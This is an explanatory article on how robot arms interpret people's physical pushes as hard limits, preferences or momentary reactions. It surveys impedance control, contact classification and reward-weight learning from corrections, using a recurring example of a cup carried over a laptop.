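# How robots can tell hard limits from preferences when people physically correct them

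## What a person may mean by pushing a robot

Physical human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots act on each other through contact. *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Farajtabar and Charbonneau, 2024) divides it into direct contact, such as touching or grasping the robot, contact through a shared object, and close side-by-side work that need not involve touch. Physical correction is a form of direct contact in which a person pushes, pulls or twists a robot to change what it is doing. It takes effect at once and needs no technical interface, which makes it an attractive way to instruct a robot in a kitchen or workshop. But it is ambiguous, because people push robots for different reasons, and what the robot should do afterwards depends on the reason.

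Consider a robot arm that carries a full cup across a desk. Its path crosses an open laptop, and a person at the desk pushes the arm aside. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, staged a version of this scene: a seven-jointed arm set out to carry a cup over a laptop, and ten volunteers had to guide it away with their hands. Those volunteers knew what they were supposed to want, because the experimenters had shown them the correct path beforehand. A person at home has had no such briefing, and could mean any of these by the same push:

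- Never carry liquid over the laptop.
- I would rather you kept farther away from it.
- My hand was in the way just now.

The arm may move equally far in all three cases. The difference shows the next day, when the robot carries another full cup across the same desk with nobody nearby to correct it.

If the person meant a limit, the robot must go round the laptop, and if there is no way round, it must not carry the cup across. A limit, which engineers call a hard constraint, is a condition the robot must satisfy whatever it would gain by breaking it. A preference, or soft constraint, is a wish that other aims can outweigh. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) borrows a definition from automated planning, in which the person would like the wish met but will accept that the robot may not meet it, because doing so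 takes too much effort or conflicts with something else. If the person meant a preference, the robot usually goes round the laptop but may cut across a corner of it when books cover the rest of the desk. A momentary reaction is a push in answer to a passing event. It should change only the present motion, so the next day the robot takes its old path.

| What the person meant | Does the change persist? | Does it apply elsewhere? | Can other aims outweigh it? |
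|---|---|---|---|
| Limit: never carry liquid over the laptop | Yes | Yes, wherever there is liquid above a laptop | No |
| Preference: I would rather you kept farther away | Yes, while the person still wants it | Yes, as one consideration among several | Yes, for instance a very long detour |
| Momentary reaction: my hand was in the way | No, it ends when the hand has gone | No | Nothing remains to weigh afterwards |

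Telling whether a limit applies in other situations is harder than the table suggests. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a safety filter that stops a robot from moving a cup of water above a laptop but lets it carry a dry sponge over the same spot. Suppose a person instead taught the robot this limit by pushing its arm away while it held the water. If the robot concluded that it should always keep its arm out of that region, it would be right that there was a limit, but it would wrongly apply the limit to the sponge as well as to water above electronics.

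The hazard also doesn't determine which row of the table a rule belongs in. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (Lee, Guo and Kavraki, 2026) treats the rule about the same cup and laptop as a soft constraint. Its planner penalizes carrying water above the laptop, reduces the penalty when a shelf stands in between, and treats only collisions and the like as absolute. Two research teams have therefore encoded the same household rule differently, even though the hazard is the same. The right row depends on what the laptop's owner would tolerate.

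A push can be urgent and still be only a momentary reaction. Song, Liang and Zheng (2025), in *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a robot whose planned path takes no account of a person's arm. The person sees the collision coming and pushes the robot clear. The robot may already have a good rule against hitting people but lack the information that an arm is there. Once the arm has gone, the robot has nothing more to learn from the push about how to carry things. An accidental bump is not a correction, because the person meant nothing by it. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) describes a neural network that uses torque signals to separate accidental contacts from intentional ones. The robot then moves away from accidental contacts and yields to intentional ones. Sorting contacts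 this way is a first step, but it does not solve the problem of the cup and the laptop, because the push there is intentional under all three readings.

### How weights and constraints steer the arm

A planner cannot use "I would rather you kept farther away" as it stands. Engineers first choose features, which are measurable properties of a motion, such as how long it takes or how many seconds the cup spends above the laptop. Each feature gets a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. The reward function is the weighted sum, and the robot looks for the motion that makes it as large as possible:

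R(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + … + θₙφₙ(ξ)

Here ξ stands for a whole motion, each φ for a feature and each θ for its weight. Losey and colleagues use this form but subtract a penalty for the person's effort in pushing. They assume the robot knows the features but only the person knows the right weights, which differ between people and can change from day to day.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a sum gives each second of travel a weight of −1 and each second above the laptop a further −5. The straight path takes 4 seconds, one of them above the laptop, and scores −9. The way round takes 6 seconds and scores −6, so the arm goes round. If a stack of books on the desk lengthens the way round to 12 seconds, that path scores −12 and the arm carries the cup over the laptop. This is the correct result if the person had a preference of just that strength, but if they had a limit in mind, it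 is what they pushed the arm to prevent.

A constraint works differently:

g(ξ) ≤ 0

The function g is any quantity that must not rise above zero, such as the number of seconds the cup spends above the laptop. The straight path then has g = 1, so the robot cannot take it, however long the detour is. If every available path has g above zero, the robot has no permissible plan and must stay where it is. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which a robot learns this kind of constraint from people's corrections, also builds g from weighted features, so preferences and limits can be made from the same features. The planner trades features against each other within a reward, but it uses a constraint only to allow or exclude a motion.

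Xie and colleagues put their constraint inside model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller plans the best sequence of actions for a short stretch ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the arm's current position. If a push moves the arm, the next plan automatically starts from the new position, so the robot can respond sensibly without learning anything from the push. The robot learns when the push also changes a weight or the constraint, and a push that is only a momentary reaction should not change either.

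### What the robot can observe

Many robot arms have a sensor in every joint that measures torque, or turning force. Each reading combines any push with everything else that loads the joint, including the arm's own weight, its acceleration and friction. To isolate the push, Song and colleagues use a mathematical model of the arm to predict the torque each joint would show if nobody were touching it, then subtract that prediction from the measurement to get a residual. The system registers a contact when the residuals, combined over all joints and smoothed over time, stay above a threshold for several samples in a row.

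It then looks for the place. A push loads the joints between the robot's base and the point of contact, and has little or no effect on joints farther out. The last joint with a sizeable residual therefore marks the segment, or link, that the person is touching. Within that link the method tries one candidate point after another. For each point s it finds the force F that best fits

residual torques ≈ J(s)ᵀF

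where the matrix J(s), called the Jacobian, records how far each joint's rotation would move that point. The method keeps the point and force that leave the smallest error, subject to a cap on how large the force may be.

Song and colleagues tried this on a seven-jointed arm that moved in a circle while a person pushed, pulled and tapped it at several links. The torques implied by the estimated forces differed from the measured torques by 0.665 newton-metres on average. This figure shows only how well the estimates fit the torques, because the researchers had no separate sensor at the person's hand to measure the real push.

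Han and Kim (2026), in *Mixture of Flow Matching and Particle Filter for Proprioception-Based Online Contact Estimation*, point out that two different forces at two different places can produce identical sensor readings, so their method tracks many candidate contacts over time. With joint torque sensors and a force sensor at the base, it located a single contact to within 0.36 centimetres on average and two simultaneous contacts to within 0.88 centimetres. *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* (2026) reports that errors in the model of the arm also significantly affect the estimated force at the tool. For example, if the model leaves out the weight of a full cup the arm is holding, the residuals will show a steady downward push that nobody is applying.

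Besides the force and location of a push, the robot can record how the push displaced its path and when. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) represents a correction using only the moment it begins, the position at which the person takes hold of the gripper, the direction in which they first move it and the position at which they let go. There may not be much more to record, because contacts can be brief. In the 750 episodes that Song, Liang and Zheng (2026) collected for *TATIC*, they lasted between 0.53 and 1.98 seconds.

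These data do not show why the person pushed. Better sensors would not reveal the reason, because a person protecting a laptop and a person protecting a hand can apply the same force at the same spot. Wang and colleagues list slow progress on the task, safety breaches and personal preference among the reasons people intervene. Intervention is not a reliable sign of failure, since Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) note in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* that people's decisions to intervene do not always match whether the robot was failing. The corrected path is also weak evidence of what the person wants. It may be only an acceptable recovery, better than what the robot was about to do but worse than what the person would have chosen. For example, someone who shoves a cup 20 centimetres clear of a laptop does not necessarily want the robot to keep that distance.

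A person may also push the robot for more than one reason. Someone whose hand is in the way may push the arm farther than needed to clear their hand, because they also disliked having the cup so near the laptop. They may have both a limit and a preference about the same thing, such as wanting the cup never to be above the laptop and preferably to stay well to the side of it. Brunke and colleagues attach several rules to a cup of water near a laptop. The robot must stay out of the space above the laptop, approach it with caution and avoid tilting the cup. A single sideways push could be about any of these rules.

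Hard limits can also concern things other than safety, and preferences can concern more than taste. Narcomey and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps a cook, for which passing the ingredients the recipe requires is a hard constraint, and of a cleaning robot that must pick up every small object from the floor. If the cleaning robot misses one, nobody gets hurt, but it has not done its job. They also assume that the robot knows its hard constraints from the start, because designers often know them and can fix them in advance, while preferences vary from user to user. If that were always true, a push could never reveal a new limit. Xie and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. Some diners feel secure with a serving robot a foot or two away and others do not, so what counts as safe varies between people, and a designer cannot specify it in advance for all of them.

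Researchers have handled this ambiguity in five ways. The oldest approach treats a push as a local disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its plan. Losey and colleagues hold that a push reveals a preference and should change the weights, while Xie and colleagues take it to mark a limit and use it to reshape the constraint. Wang and colleagues attribute to Bobu and colleagues the view that a robot should learn less from a push when none of its hypotheses explains the push well. The fifth view is that the robot should first classify the push, as in *TATIC*, where the classes are commands to guide, yield, slow, stop or switch targets. Researchers disagree about whether pushes can distinguish a limit from a strong preference at all, how much the timing of a push reveals, and whether the robot also needs to use language, changes in the scene or questions of its own. In a manipulation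 test in *QuickLAP* (2025), pushes alone failed to distinguish avoiding an obstacle from reaching the goal, and adding language cut the error in the learned weights by more than half. Underlying these differences is a disagreement about whether it is worse for a robot to carry coffee over the laptop again the next day or to detour permanently around a spot where a hand was for only a second.

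## The view that a push is a local event to absorb and forget

A robot built on this view yields to a push and then resumes its old path. If someone pushes its arm away from a laptop while it is carrying a cup of coffee, it will still carry tomorrow's cup over the laptop.

One good reason to build robots this way is that they have to respond safely to contact without waiting to interpret it. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety constraints, divides a typical collision into a brief impact and a second phase in which the robot keeps pushing the person or traps them against something. An arm that gives way at once limits the force in that second phase, whatever the person meant.

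A single push is also weak evidence. Somebody chose the planned path with care, the push lasted perhaps a second, and it fits all three readings of the laptop scene. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows when a robot would be right to learn nothing from it:

P(θ | push) ∝ P(push | θ) × P(θ)

Here θ stands for what the person wants, P(θ) is the probability the robot gave it before the push, and the left-hand side is the posterior, its probability afterwards. If people are equally likely to push no matter what they want, P(push | θ) is the same for every θ and the posterior equals the prior. Losey and colleagues, who reject this view, point out that treating pushes as random disturbances amounts to assuming this. The assumption is too strong for the laptop, because people who worry about their laptops presumably push cups away from them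 more often than people who don't. But it is a fair approximation where most pushes are responses to passing events, such as a hand in the way.

### A spring around the planned path

The usual way to build such a robot is impedance control, which the engineer Neville Hogan proposed in 1985. The controller makes the arm behave as though a spring and a damper connected it to its planned position:

M(ẍ − ẍᵣ) + B(ẋ − ẋᵣ) + K(x − xᵣ) = f

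The arm's position is x, and the position it should have at that moment is xᵣ. One dot marks a velocity and two dots mark an acceleration. The force of the push is f. The designer chooses the apparent mass M, the damping B and the stiffness K.

Suppose K is 200 newtons per metre and the person pushes steadily with 20 newtons. Once the arm has settled, only the spring term is left, so the arm stays 20 ÷ 200 = 0.1 metres off its path for as long as the person keeps pushing. When they let go, f drops to zero and the spring pulls the arm back. With an apparent mass of 2 kilograms and a damping of 40 newton-seconds per metre, the arm is within half a centimetre of the path after half a second. A stiffer arm moves less. *MOMO* (2026), a system for teaching robots by touch, speech and a graphical interface, resets its arm to 1,000 newtons per metre after each motion, and at that stiffness the same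 push would shift it by 2 centimetres.

The planned position keeps moving during the push, so when the person lets go, the arm returns to the current planned position rather than to where the person first touched it. The push keeps the cup away from the laptop only if the person holds on until the planned position has passed it. Otherwise, the cup swings back over the keyboard.

Admittance control aims for the same behaviour but reverses the calculation. As *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains, an impedance controller measures how far the arm is from its target and commands the motors to produce the force a spring would exert at that distance. An admittance controller measures the contact force and shifts the position target by the distance a spring would give under that force. *Impedance Control via Generalized Output Regulation* (Cruz Neto, Shime and Boaventura, 2026) notes that Hogan's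 original impedance scheme needs a complete model of the robot. It also proves that an admittance controller whose inner loop uses only the position error cannot, in general, reproduce the chosen spring exactly, however carefully it is tuned. On a real arm, the 10 centimetres in the example may therefore be only approximate.

The spring is optional. *Compliance while resisting* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out because it would keep drawing the arm towards a set position while a person led it by hand. Its controller also replaces the usual damping with damping modelled on a shear-thickening fluid, which yields to a gentle touch and stiffens under a sharp knock. The arm then follows a guiding hand but resists a ball that hits it, and no software has to label either contact. In the paper's experiments, it withstood hard impacts better than an ordinary admittance controller. But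 the arm's response depends on how fast and hard a contact is, not on the reason for it, so someone who slaps it away from a laptop in alarm would presumably meet the same resistance as the ball.

### Bending the next stretch of path

Under plain impedance control the person has to work against the spring the whole time. Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reduced that effort by letting a push bend the planned path as well, though only the next stretch of it. Their method stores this stretch as a row of waypoints γ, a short time δ apart, and changes them according to the current force f:

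γ_new = γ + μδHf

The number μ sets how readily the path bends. H is a fixed, smooth hump that is zero at the first two and last two waypoints, so the bent stretch joins the old path without a jump in force. To find its shape, Losey and O'Malley assumed that the person would keep pushing in the same way, and looked for the bend that followed the push as far as possible while keeping jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, low, as it is in people's own reaching movements. The update repeats and the bend grows while the push lasts. After the push ends, the plan rejoins the original path within a fixed time (1.25 seconds in their experiment).

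In that experiment, ten people held the handle of a wrist exoskeleton and steered a ring around a circle on a screen. The robot could follow the circle by itself but had no information about two obstacles on it, so the participants had to push the ring clear of them. With path bending added, the average torque they applied fell from 4.64 to 2.25 newton-metres, and the share of time they spent pushing from 57.9% to 20.8%. The movements were also smoother. Accuracy may have suffered a little. The ring touched obstacles for 1.41% of the time with bending and 0.71% without, and it strayed farther from the circle between obstacles. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only ten participants the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy.

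Each participant made 65 revolutions with each controller, 50 of them for practice. The method is designed to keep nothing from one revolution to the next, so on the last revolution the robot's plan still ran straight through the same two obstacles.

Losey and O'Malley suggest a safeguard in which the robot checks a bent path against its joint limits and any known obstacles before adopting it, and keeps the previous path if the new one fails. This prevents a push from making the robot's plan break a limit already in its software, but it doesn't let the robot learn a new limit from the push.

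### Sorting accidents from deliberate pushes

An arm on a spring yields to anyone, including a person who has stumbled into it. Losey and O'Malley dealt with this by ignoring weak forces. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes a full sequence in which the robot detects a collision, finds the link involved, estimates the force, classifies the contact and picks a reaction, but notes that in practice companies set collaborative robots to stop at any collision. People can't steer a robot by hand if it stops whenever they touch it, so *MOMO* switches the collision stop off while it monitors for intentional pushes, and ignores forces below 7 newtons. With the stop off, it matters more that the robot can distinguish intentional pushes from accidental contact.

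*A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* does this with two recurrent neural networks, which read a signal step by step. The robot first subtracts the forces that its own task should produce, such as the drag of a sponge on a table, which the researchers modelled from five demonstrations. It attributes the remainder to a person. The first network uses the size of the remaining joint torques to detect whether anyone is touching the arm. If so, the second uses the size of the estimated force and torque at the point of contact to estimate whether the contact is intentional. Each network has a layer of 100 long short-term memory units, which can retain information over many time steps, followed by layers that convert the result into a probability.

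Both networks receive only the strength of the contact and how it changes over time. The researchers left out its direction so that the networks would work for pushes from any side. This makes sense for spotting accidents, but it discards the fact that the person pushed the cup *away from the laptop*.

One person supplied the training data, about 14 minutes for the first network and 5 for the second. When that person tested the system, the first network classified 93.7% of time samples correctly and the second 89.3%. With four new people, accuracy fell to 88.7% and 81.6%. The networks had the most trouble with accidental contact. With the new people, the second network missed more than a quarter of the accidental samples, and more than a quarter of the samples it labeled accidental were intentional. Some of these errors occur at the start of a contact, when the networks have little data.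 In one demonstration the system took up to a second to recognize an intentional push, and some of the brief pushes recorded for *TATIC* were shorter than that.

The robot's reaction depends on the class and on where the person touches it:

| Contact | Reaction | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional, at the gripper | The arm follows the hand | The person stops pushing |
| Intentional, elsewhere on the arm | The joints rearrange themselves while the gripper carries on with its task | The person stops pushing |
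| Accidental | The arm moves away from the person | A computed measure of the person's safety has recovered |

The first reaction uses admittance control without a spring. At the settings in the study, a 20-newton push lasting half a second would move the gripper about 10 centimetres, and nothing would pull it back until the robot resumed its task. The software that switches between behaviours therefore discards the effect of the push. The robot also had hard constraints throughout, including a limit on how far it could tilt a mug. These held even while a person moved the arm, but the researchers had set them beforehand and no push could change them.

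More recent classifiers have broadly the same aim. Human Robot Collaboration LAB's *Real-Time Classification of Intentional and Unintentional Physical Contacts Using Joint Torque Patterns* (2025) separates deliberate contacts from collisions by applying a set of decision trees to as little as 200 milliseconds of data. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (Hehli, Heiniger and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that identifies what the arm has touched. It uses no camera or artificial skin, only the joint torques and the gaps between the commanded and actual positions and speeds of the joints. In live tests with 200-millisecond windows, it distinguished a human from PVC pipe and aluminium with 91% accuracy and recognized all 30 human contacts. However, the "human" was a dummy arm fixed in place, and the robot repeated motions from its training.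 The robot ran into the object in every case, so the data included no examples of people pushing the robot.

Even if all of this worked perfectly on the arm with the coffee cup, the robot would know only that a person had pushed it on purpose, not whether the push expressed a limit, a preference or a momentary reaction. A project description from the University of Waterloo's *Classification of Physical Human-Robot Interaction from Joint Sensor Feedback* suggests the difficulty by listing accidental bumps, helpful adjustments and pushes that get the robot out of danger. A classifier with only two classes would group the last two together, which does no harm if the robot will forget the push anyway but matters a great deal if it is supposed to learn from it.

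### Having to push again

The main objection is that people have to make the same correction over and over. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) raises this about shared control, in which person and robot take turns to lead: the person can correct the motion for the moment, but the robot's long-term behaviour stays the same. Losey and colleagues tested this in a simulation of the cup and the laptop. A robot that learned from the pushes kept clear of the laptop by itself after four corrections, while one that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort. Volunteers working with a real arm also had less work when the robot learned than when it used impedance control. However, these comparisons favour learning partly by design, because the simulated person had a lasting wish about the laptop and the experimenters had given the volunteers one,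 so nobody in either test pushed just because their hand was in the way.

Defenders of the older approach can reply that a robot that forgets can't learn the wrong thing from a push. Another simulation by the same researchers shows how a robot that learns can make this mistake. A simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table but, being clumsy, also tended to pull it towards their own body. The robot treated both movements as intended, and the person had to push again to undo the second. A robot that responded like a spring would have returned to its path and learned neither. But the researchers compared only two learning robots, so the result doesn't show that forgetting would have been less trouble overall.

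The reply also assumes that the original path was good. A robot that forgets a push goes back to its designer's guess about the best path. If the designer didn't consider laptops, the robot will carry the cup over the laptop whenever the owner isn't there to correct it.

The argument from weak evidence gets weaker as pushes accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the owner has a lasting wish about the laptop, and that a push at that spot is twice as likely if she does. One push raises the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%, and leaving the plan alone is still reasonable. If she pushes the arm aside at the same place on five separate days, and each push counts as independent evidence, the odds reach 32 to 9, or about 78%. A robot that forgets each push would still start the next day at 1 to 9, but one that kept count would have good reason to change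 its path. It still could not tell from the five pushes whether she had a limit or a preference in mind.

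## The view that a push reveals a preference

A robot built on this view changes its weights at the first push, while the arm is still moving. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) made the original case for this in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, and the same four researchers developed it further in the work by Losey and colleagues described earlier. They argue that because the robot plans the path that scores best under its current weights, a person who takes the trouble to push the arm off that path presumably thinks another path is better. The weights must therefore be wrong, and the push is evidence about how to change them.

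A deliberate push doesn't necessarily mean that the robot's weights are wrong. A person may push the robot on purpose because her hand is in the way, even when the weights are good. Bajcsy and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the robot already knows every feature that matters and that the person pushes only to correct how it weighs them.

Their robot uses what it learns to finish the current motion properly, but they leave open when it should apply the new weights to later tasks. For a push to teach the robot a lasting preference, it would also have to keep those weights for later tasks, such as handling a cup the next day.

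### From a push to new weights

To learn from a push, the robot needs the probability of that push under each possible set of weights θ. Losey and colleagues assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually push towards what they want but sometimes miss. In the model, a push becomes about 2.7 times as likely for each extra unit of reward it leads to.

Calculating the value of a momentary force is too slow for a moving arm, so the robot first converts the force into a whole path. It bends its planned path ξᵣ in the direction of the push, much as in the path-bending method of the previous section, to get a new path ξₕ. It doesn't simply adopt this path, though. It takes ξₕ as an estimate of the path the person had in mind, and gives it the probability

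P(ξₕ | ξᵣ, θ) ∝ exp( θ·Φ(ξₕ) − λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖² )

Φ(ξ) lists the total of each feature along a path, so θ·Φ(ξₕ) is the reward for the bent path. The other term is a penalty on effort, weighted by the constant λ. People don't push a robot arm a long way for a small gain, so the model makes large corrections less likely unless they bring a large reward.

To get an actual probability, the robot would have to divide by the total over every path the person could have chosen. Losey and colleagues approximate that total with Laplace's method, which looks only at paths close to the robot's own. The result is

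P(ξₕ | ξᵣ, θ) ≈ exp( θ·ΔΦ − λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖² ), where ΔΦ = Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ)

The robot also needs a prior. Theirs is Gaussian, a bell curve centred on the robot's starting weights θ̂₀:

P(θ) ∝ exp( −‖θ − θ̂₀‖² / 2α )

A large α means that the robot gives up its starting weights easily. Multiplying the two expressions, taking the logarithm and keeping only the terms that contain θ leaves

θ·ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ̂₀‖² / 2α

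The most probable weights are those that make this as large as possible. At that point its slope, ΔΦ − (θ − θ̂₀)/α, is zero, so θ = θ̂₀ + αΔΦ. If there are several pushes, their feature differences add up, and the robot can handle each push as it comes:

θ̂_new = θ̂_old + αΔΦ

The robot raises its weight on a feature if the bent path has more of that feature than the planned path, and lowers it if the bent path has less.

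The effort penalty drops out of the rule because it doesn't contain θ. A harder or longer push still changes the weights more, but only because it bends the path farther or triggers more updates. The robot doesn't separately infer anything from a person's willingness to struggle with a stiff arm, although someone who does so might have more than a mild preference.

After each update, the robot plans a new path from the start of the task and follows it with the spring-like controller described earlier. If it replanned from wherever the person had pushed the arm, she would feel no resistance and couldn't tell whether the robot's plan still differed from hers. Because the weights apply everywhere, an arm that a person pushes away from one obstacle will also stay farther from the next one.

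These shortcuts worsened performance only slightly in the one case where Losey and colleagues could check them, a simple simulation with a single unknown weight. They compared the rule with a fuller calculation that tracked the probability of each possible weight. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, the normalized regret, a measure of the reward lost compared with the ideal path, was 0.62 for the rule and 0.55 for the fuller calculation. However, even the fuller calculation assumes that all uncertainty about θ will disappear at the next moment, so neither robot acts to find out what the person wants. Bajcsy and colleagues expect that robots with more features will have to gather such information actively.

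### When one push changes several features

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot on the desk uses three features: seconds of travel, seconds above the laptop and seconds near the edge of the desk. Its weights are −1, 0 and −2, so it dislikes delay and the edge but doesn't care about the laptop. The straight path takes 4 seconds, one of them above the laptop. The owner pushes the arm off the laptop and, because of where she is sitting, towards the edge. The bent path takes 4.1 seconds, with 0.4 above the laptop and 0.4 near the edge. The feature difference is therefore

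ΔΦ = (+0.1, −0.6, +0.4)

With α = 5, the weights change by +0.5, −3 and +2, which makes them −0.5, −3 and 0. The robot has learned to avoid the laptop, but it also now gives delay half as much weight as before and the edge none. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. To prevent it, they assume that the person means to change only one feature at any moment. The robot picks the feature that changed most, here the laptop, and updates only that weight. The table shows how each version affects the robot's choice of path.

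| Path | Travel, laptop, edge (seconds) | Score before the push | Score after updating every weight | Score after updating the laptop weight only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 4, 1, 0 | **−4** | −5 | −7 |
| Behind the laptop | 6, 0, 0 | −6 | −3 | **−6** |
| Along the edge | 5, 0, 1 | −7 | **−2.5** | −7 |

If the robot updates every weight, it will carry a full cup along the edge of the desk, and the owner will have to push it again to undo a change she didn't intend. If it updates only one weight, it will carry the cup behind the laptop instead.

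Losey and colleagues derive the one-at-a-time rule from a second probability model. For each weight, they predict how the feature totals would change if only that weight were wrong, then choose the weight whose prediction best matches the push. Computing these predictions takes too long, so they assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. They then need only find the largest entry in ΔΦ. Comparing entries makes sense only if the features have comparable scales, so they normalize the features. The person can still correct several features in one push because the robot chooses a weight again at every moment.

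In simulation, the rule reduced the corrections needed from the clumsy person in the previous section, who pulled the cup towards their own body while trying to lower it. That person had to correct the all-at-once robot at 5.24 moments on average and the one-at-a-time robot at 3.56. The two robots behaved identically when the simulated person made no mistakes.

But the feature that changed most may not be the one the person cared about. If the owner's push had moved the cup farther along the edge than off the laptop, the robot would have updated the edge weight and left the laptop weight at zero. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it relative to the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, so a robot can fit the correction perfectly while learning the wrong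 explanation. In one of their tests, a cup stood beside the laptop, and the robot had to work out from example motions that only the laptop mattered. When the examples were given by moving the robot, all four models tested failed and marked the area around both objects as one to avoid.

### How people got on with robots that learn

The first user study by Losey and colleagues had ten participants, all with technical backgrounds, and compared the learning robot with one that used impedance control alone. The robot made a different mistake in each of three tasks: it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table or took it over the laptop. Each motion lasted 15 seconds. Participants tried every task twice with each robot, and the researchers asked them to push as little as possible.

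The learning robot needed less force and less time in contact, and it came closer to the correct path. All three differences were significant (p < 0.0001). Participants also filled in a questionnaire, with answers from 1 to 7. Higher scores in the table are always better, so a high score for surprise means the robot was not surprising.

| What participants rated | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
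| The robot understood what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| It needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| It worked with them | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| They could anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Its response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The first three differences are large. The last two, which measure predictability, are small and not significant, although the researchers had expected people to find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. A spring gives way in much the same way every time, whereas a robot with new weights may change the rest of its path, and the person sees only the new motion. With ten participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who pushes because of a limit,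 since she can see that the arm now avoids the laptop but can't tell from its motion how firmly.

In each of these tasks the robot had only one weight to learn, so the study could not test for unintended learning. The researchers tested for it in a second study, with twelve people and a robot that used three features: path length, height above the table and the angle of the cup. In one task only the height was wrong, and in the other both the height and the angle were. Participants knew which version of the update they were using, but nobody told them to correct one thing at a time.

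When both features were wrong, the one-at-a-time robot ended up with weights closer to the correct ones. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants said they had less to undo. However, they spent about as much time and force correcting each robot, and the robots' motions were about equally good overall. The case for the rule is therefore that it leaves the robot with better weights when there are several things to fix.

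### Several pushes and other kinds of feedback

The update rule treats each push as separate evidence, which can go wrong when one push makes sense only together with another. Mengxi Li and colleagues give an example in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*. Two robot arms are carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table, and the person can move only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm away from the wet patch squeezes the bag, and pushing the second arm the same way restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone concludes that the person doesn't mind squashed groceries.

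Their method scores the whole sequence of K pushes under each candidate set of weights θ:

D(θ) = Σₜ αᴷ⁻ᵗ R(ξₕᵗ, θ) − γ Σₜ ‖aₜ‖²

The first sum adds up the rewards of the paths after each push, with α now setting how much the earlier ones count. The second is the total effort, where aₜ is the force of push t and γ is the weight on effort. The robot then compares D(θ) with the best score that any sequence of K pushes could have achieved if θ were what the person wanted. If the person could have done much better under θ, for instance by pushing less, then θ is probably not what the person wants. Effort thus counts as evidence here, unlike in the simpler rule. Finding the best sequence is slow because the robot must choose both when and how to push, so it finds the sequence beforehand for each candidate θ and looks up the answer during the task.

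Nine people tried this with two real robot arms, and the robot had to identify the correct set of weights among three. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the sequence of pushes, 53% when it compared only the final path with the original, and 31%, no better than guessing, when it judged each push separately. In a browser simulation with fifteen other people, using the final path worked about as well as using the sequence when there was only one robot to correct. The sequence mattered most when no single path could show everything the person wanted.

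If the owner pushes the cup away from the laptop and then away from the edge of the desk, this could let the robot infer that she cares about both. But each candidate it considers is still a set of weights, so it can't infer a rule like "never over the laptop".

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, combine pushes with two other kinds of feedback. In a demonstration the person guides the arm through the whole task, and in a ranking she says which of several motions she likes best. Their robot needs no list of features. A neural network assigns a reward directly to each state, and training adjusts it until the person's choices score higher than the alternatives. The probability that a corrected stretch of path ξ_c is better than an alternative ξ̂ is

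P(ξ_c is better) = exp R(ξ_c) / ( exp R(ξ_c) + exp R(ξ̂) )

One of the alternatives is the stretch of motion the robot had planned. The others are slightly distorted copies of the correction, so this method assumes that the person put the arm about where she wanted it. After a hurried 20-centimetre shove, the robot will learn that 20 centimetres is better than 15 or 25. Wang and Fitzgerald assume only that the new motion is better than the one it replaced. In their tests on 876 corrections by 120 people, such comparisons were particularly effective for inferring a person's goal.

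Mehta and Losey trained three such networks on the same feedback. When the networks rank two motions differently, the robot can show the person both and ask which is better, rather than only waiting for pushes. In their user study, fifteen people each taught a real robot arm one of three tasks. Each person used the combined method, giving two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings, and three other methods, giving six pieces of feedback for each. The combined method came closer to the intended motion than two of the others on every task, and beat the third on the task of keeping away from the person. Participants rated it the best learner but didn't find it significantly easier to teach.

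The network works without features, but in tests with simulated teachers who gave demonstrations and corrections, methods given all the relevant features did as well or better. When the robot lacked a feature for the laptop, the network did better than both comparison methods. One of them kept explaining the pushes with the feature it had. The other tried to learn the missing feature from extra demonstrations, but still ended up farther from the intended motion than the network did.

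### Copying the motion without asking why

Much current work on correcting robots does not infer a reward. Many robots now run on a policy, usually a neural network that maps sensor readings directly to the next action. Researchers improve the policy with dataset aggregation (DAgger). People watch the robot and supply better actions where it fails, then add these corrections to the training data and retrain the policy to copy them.

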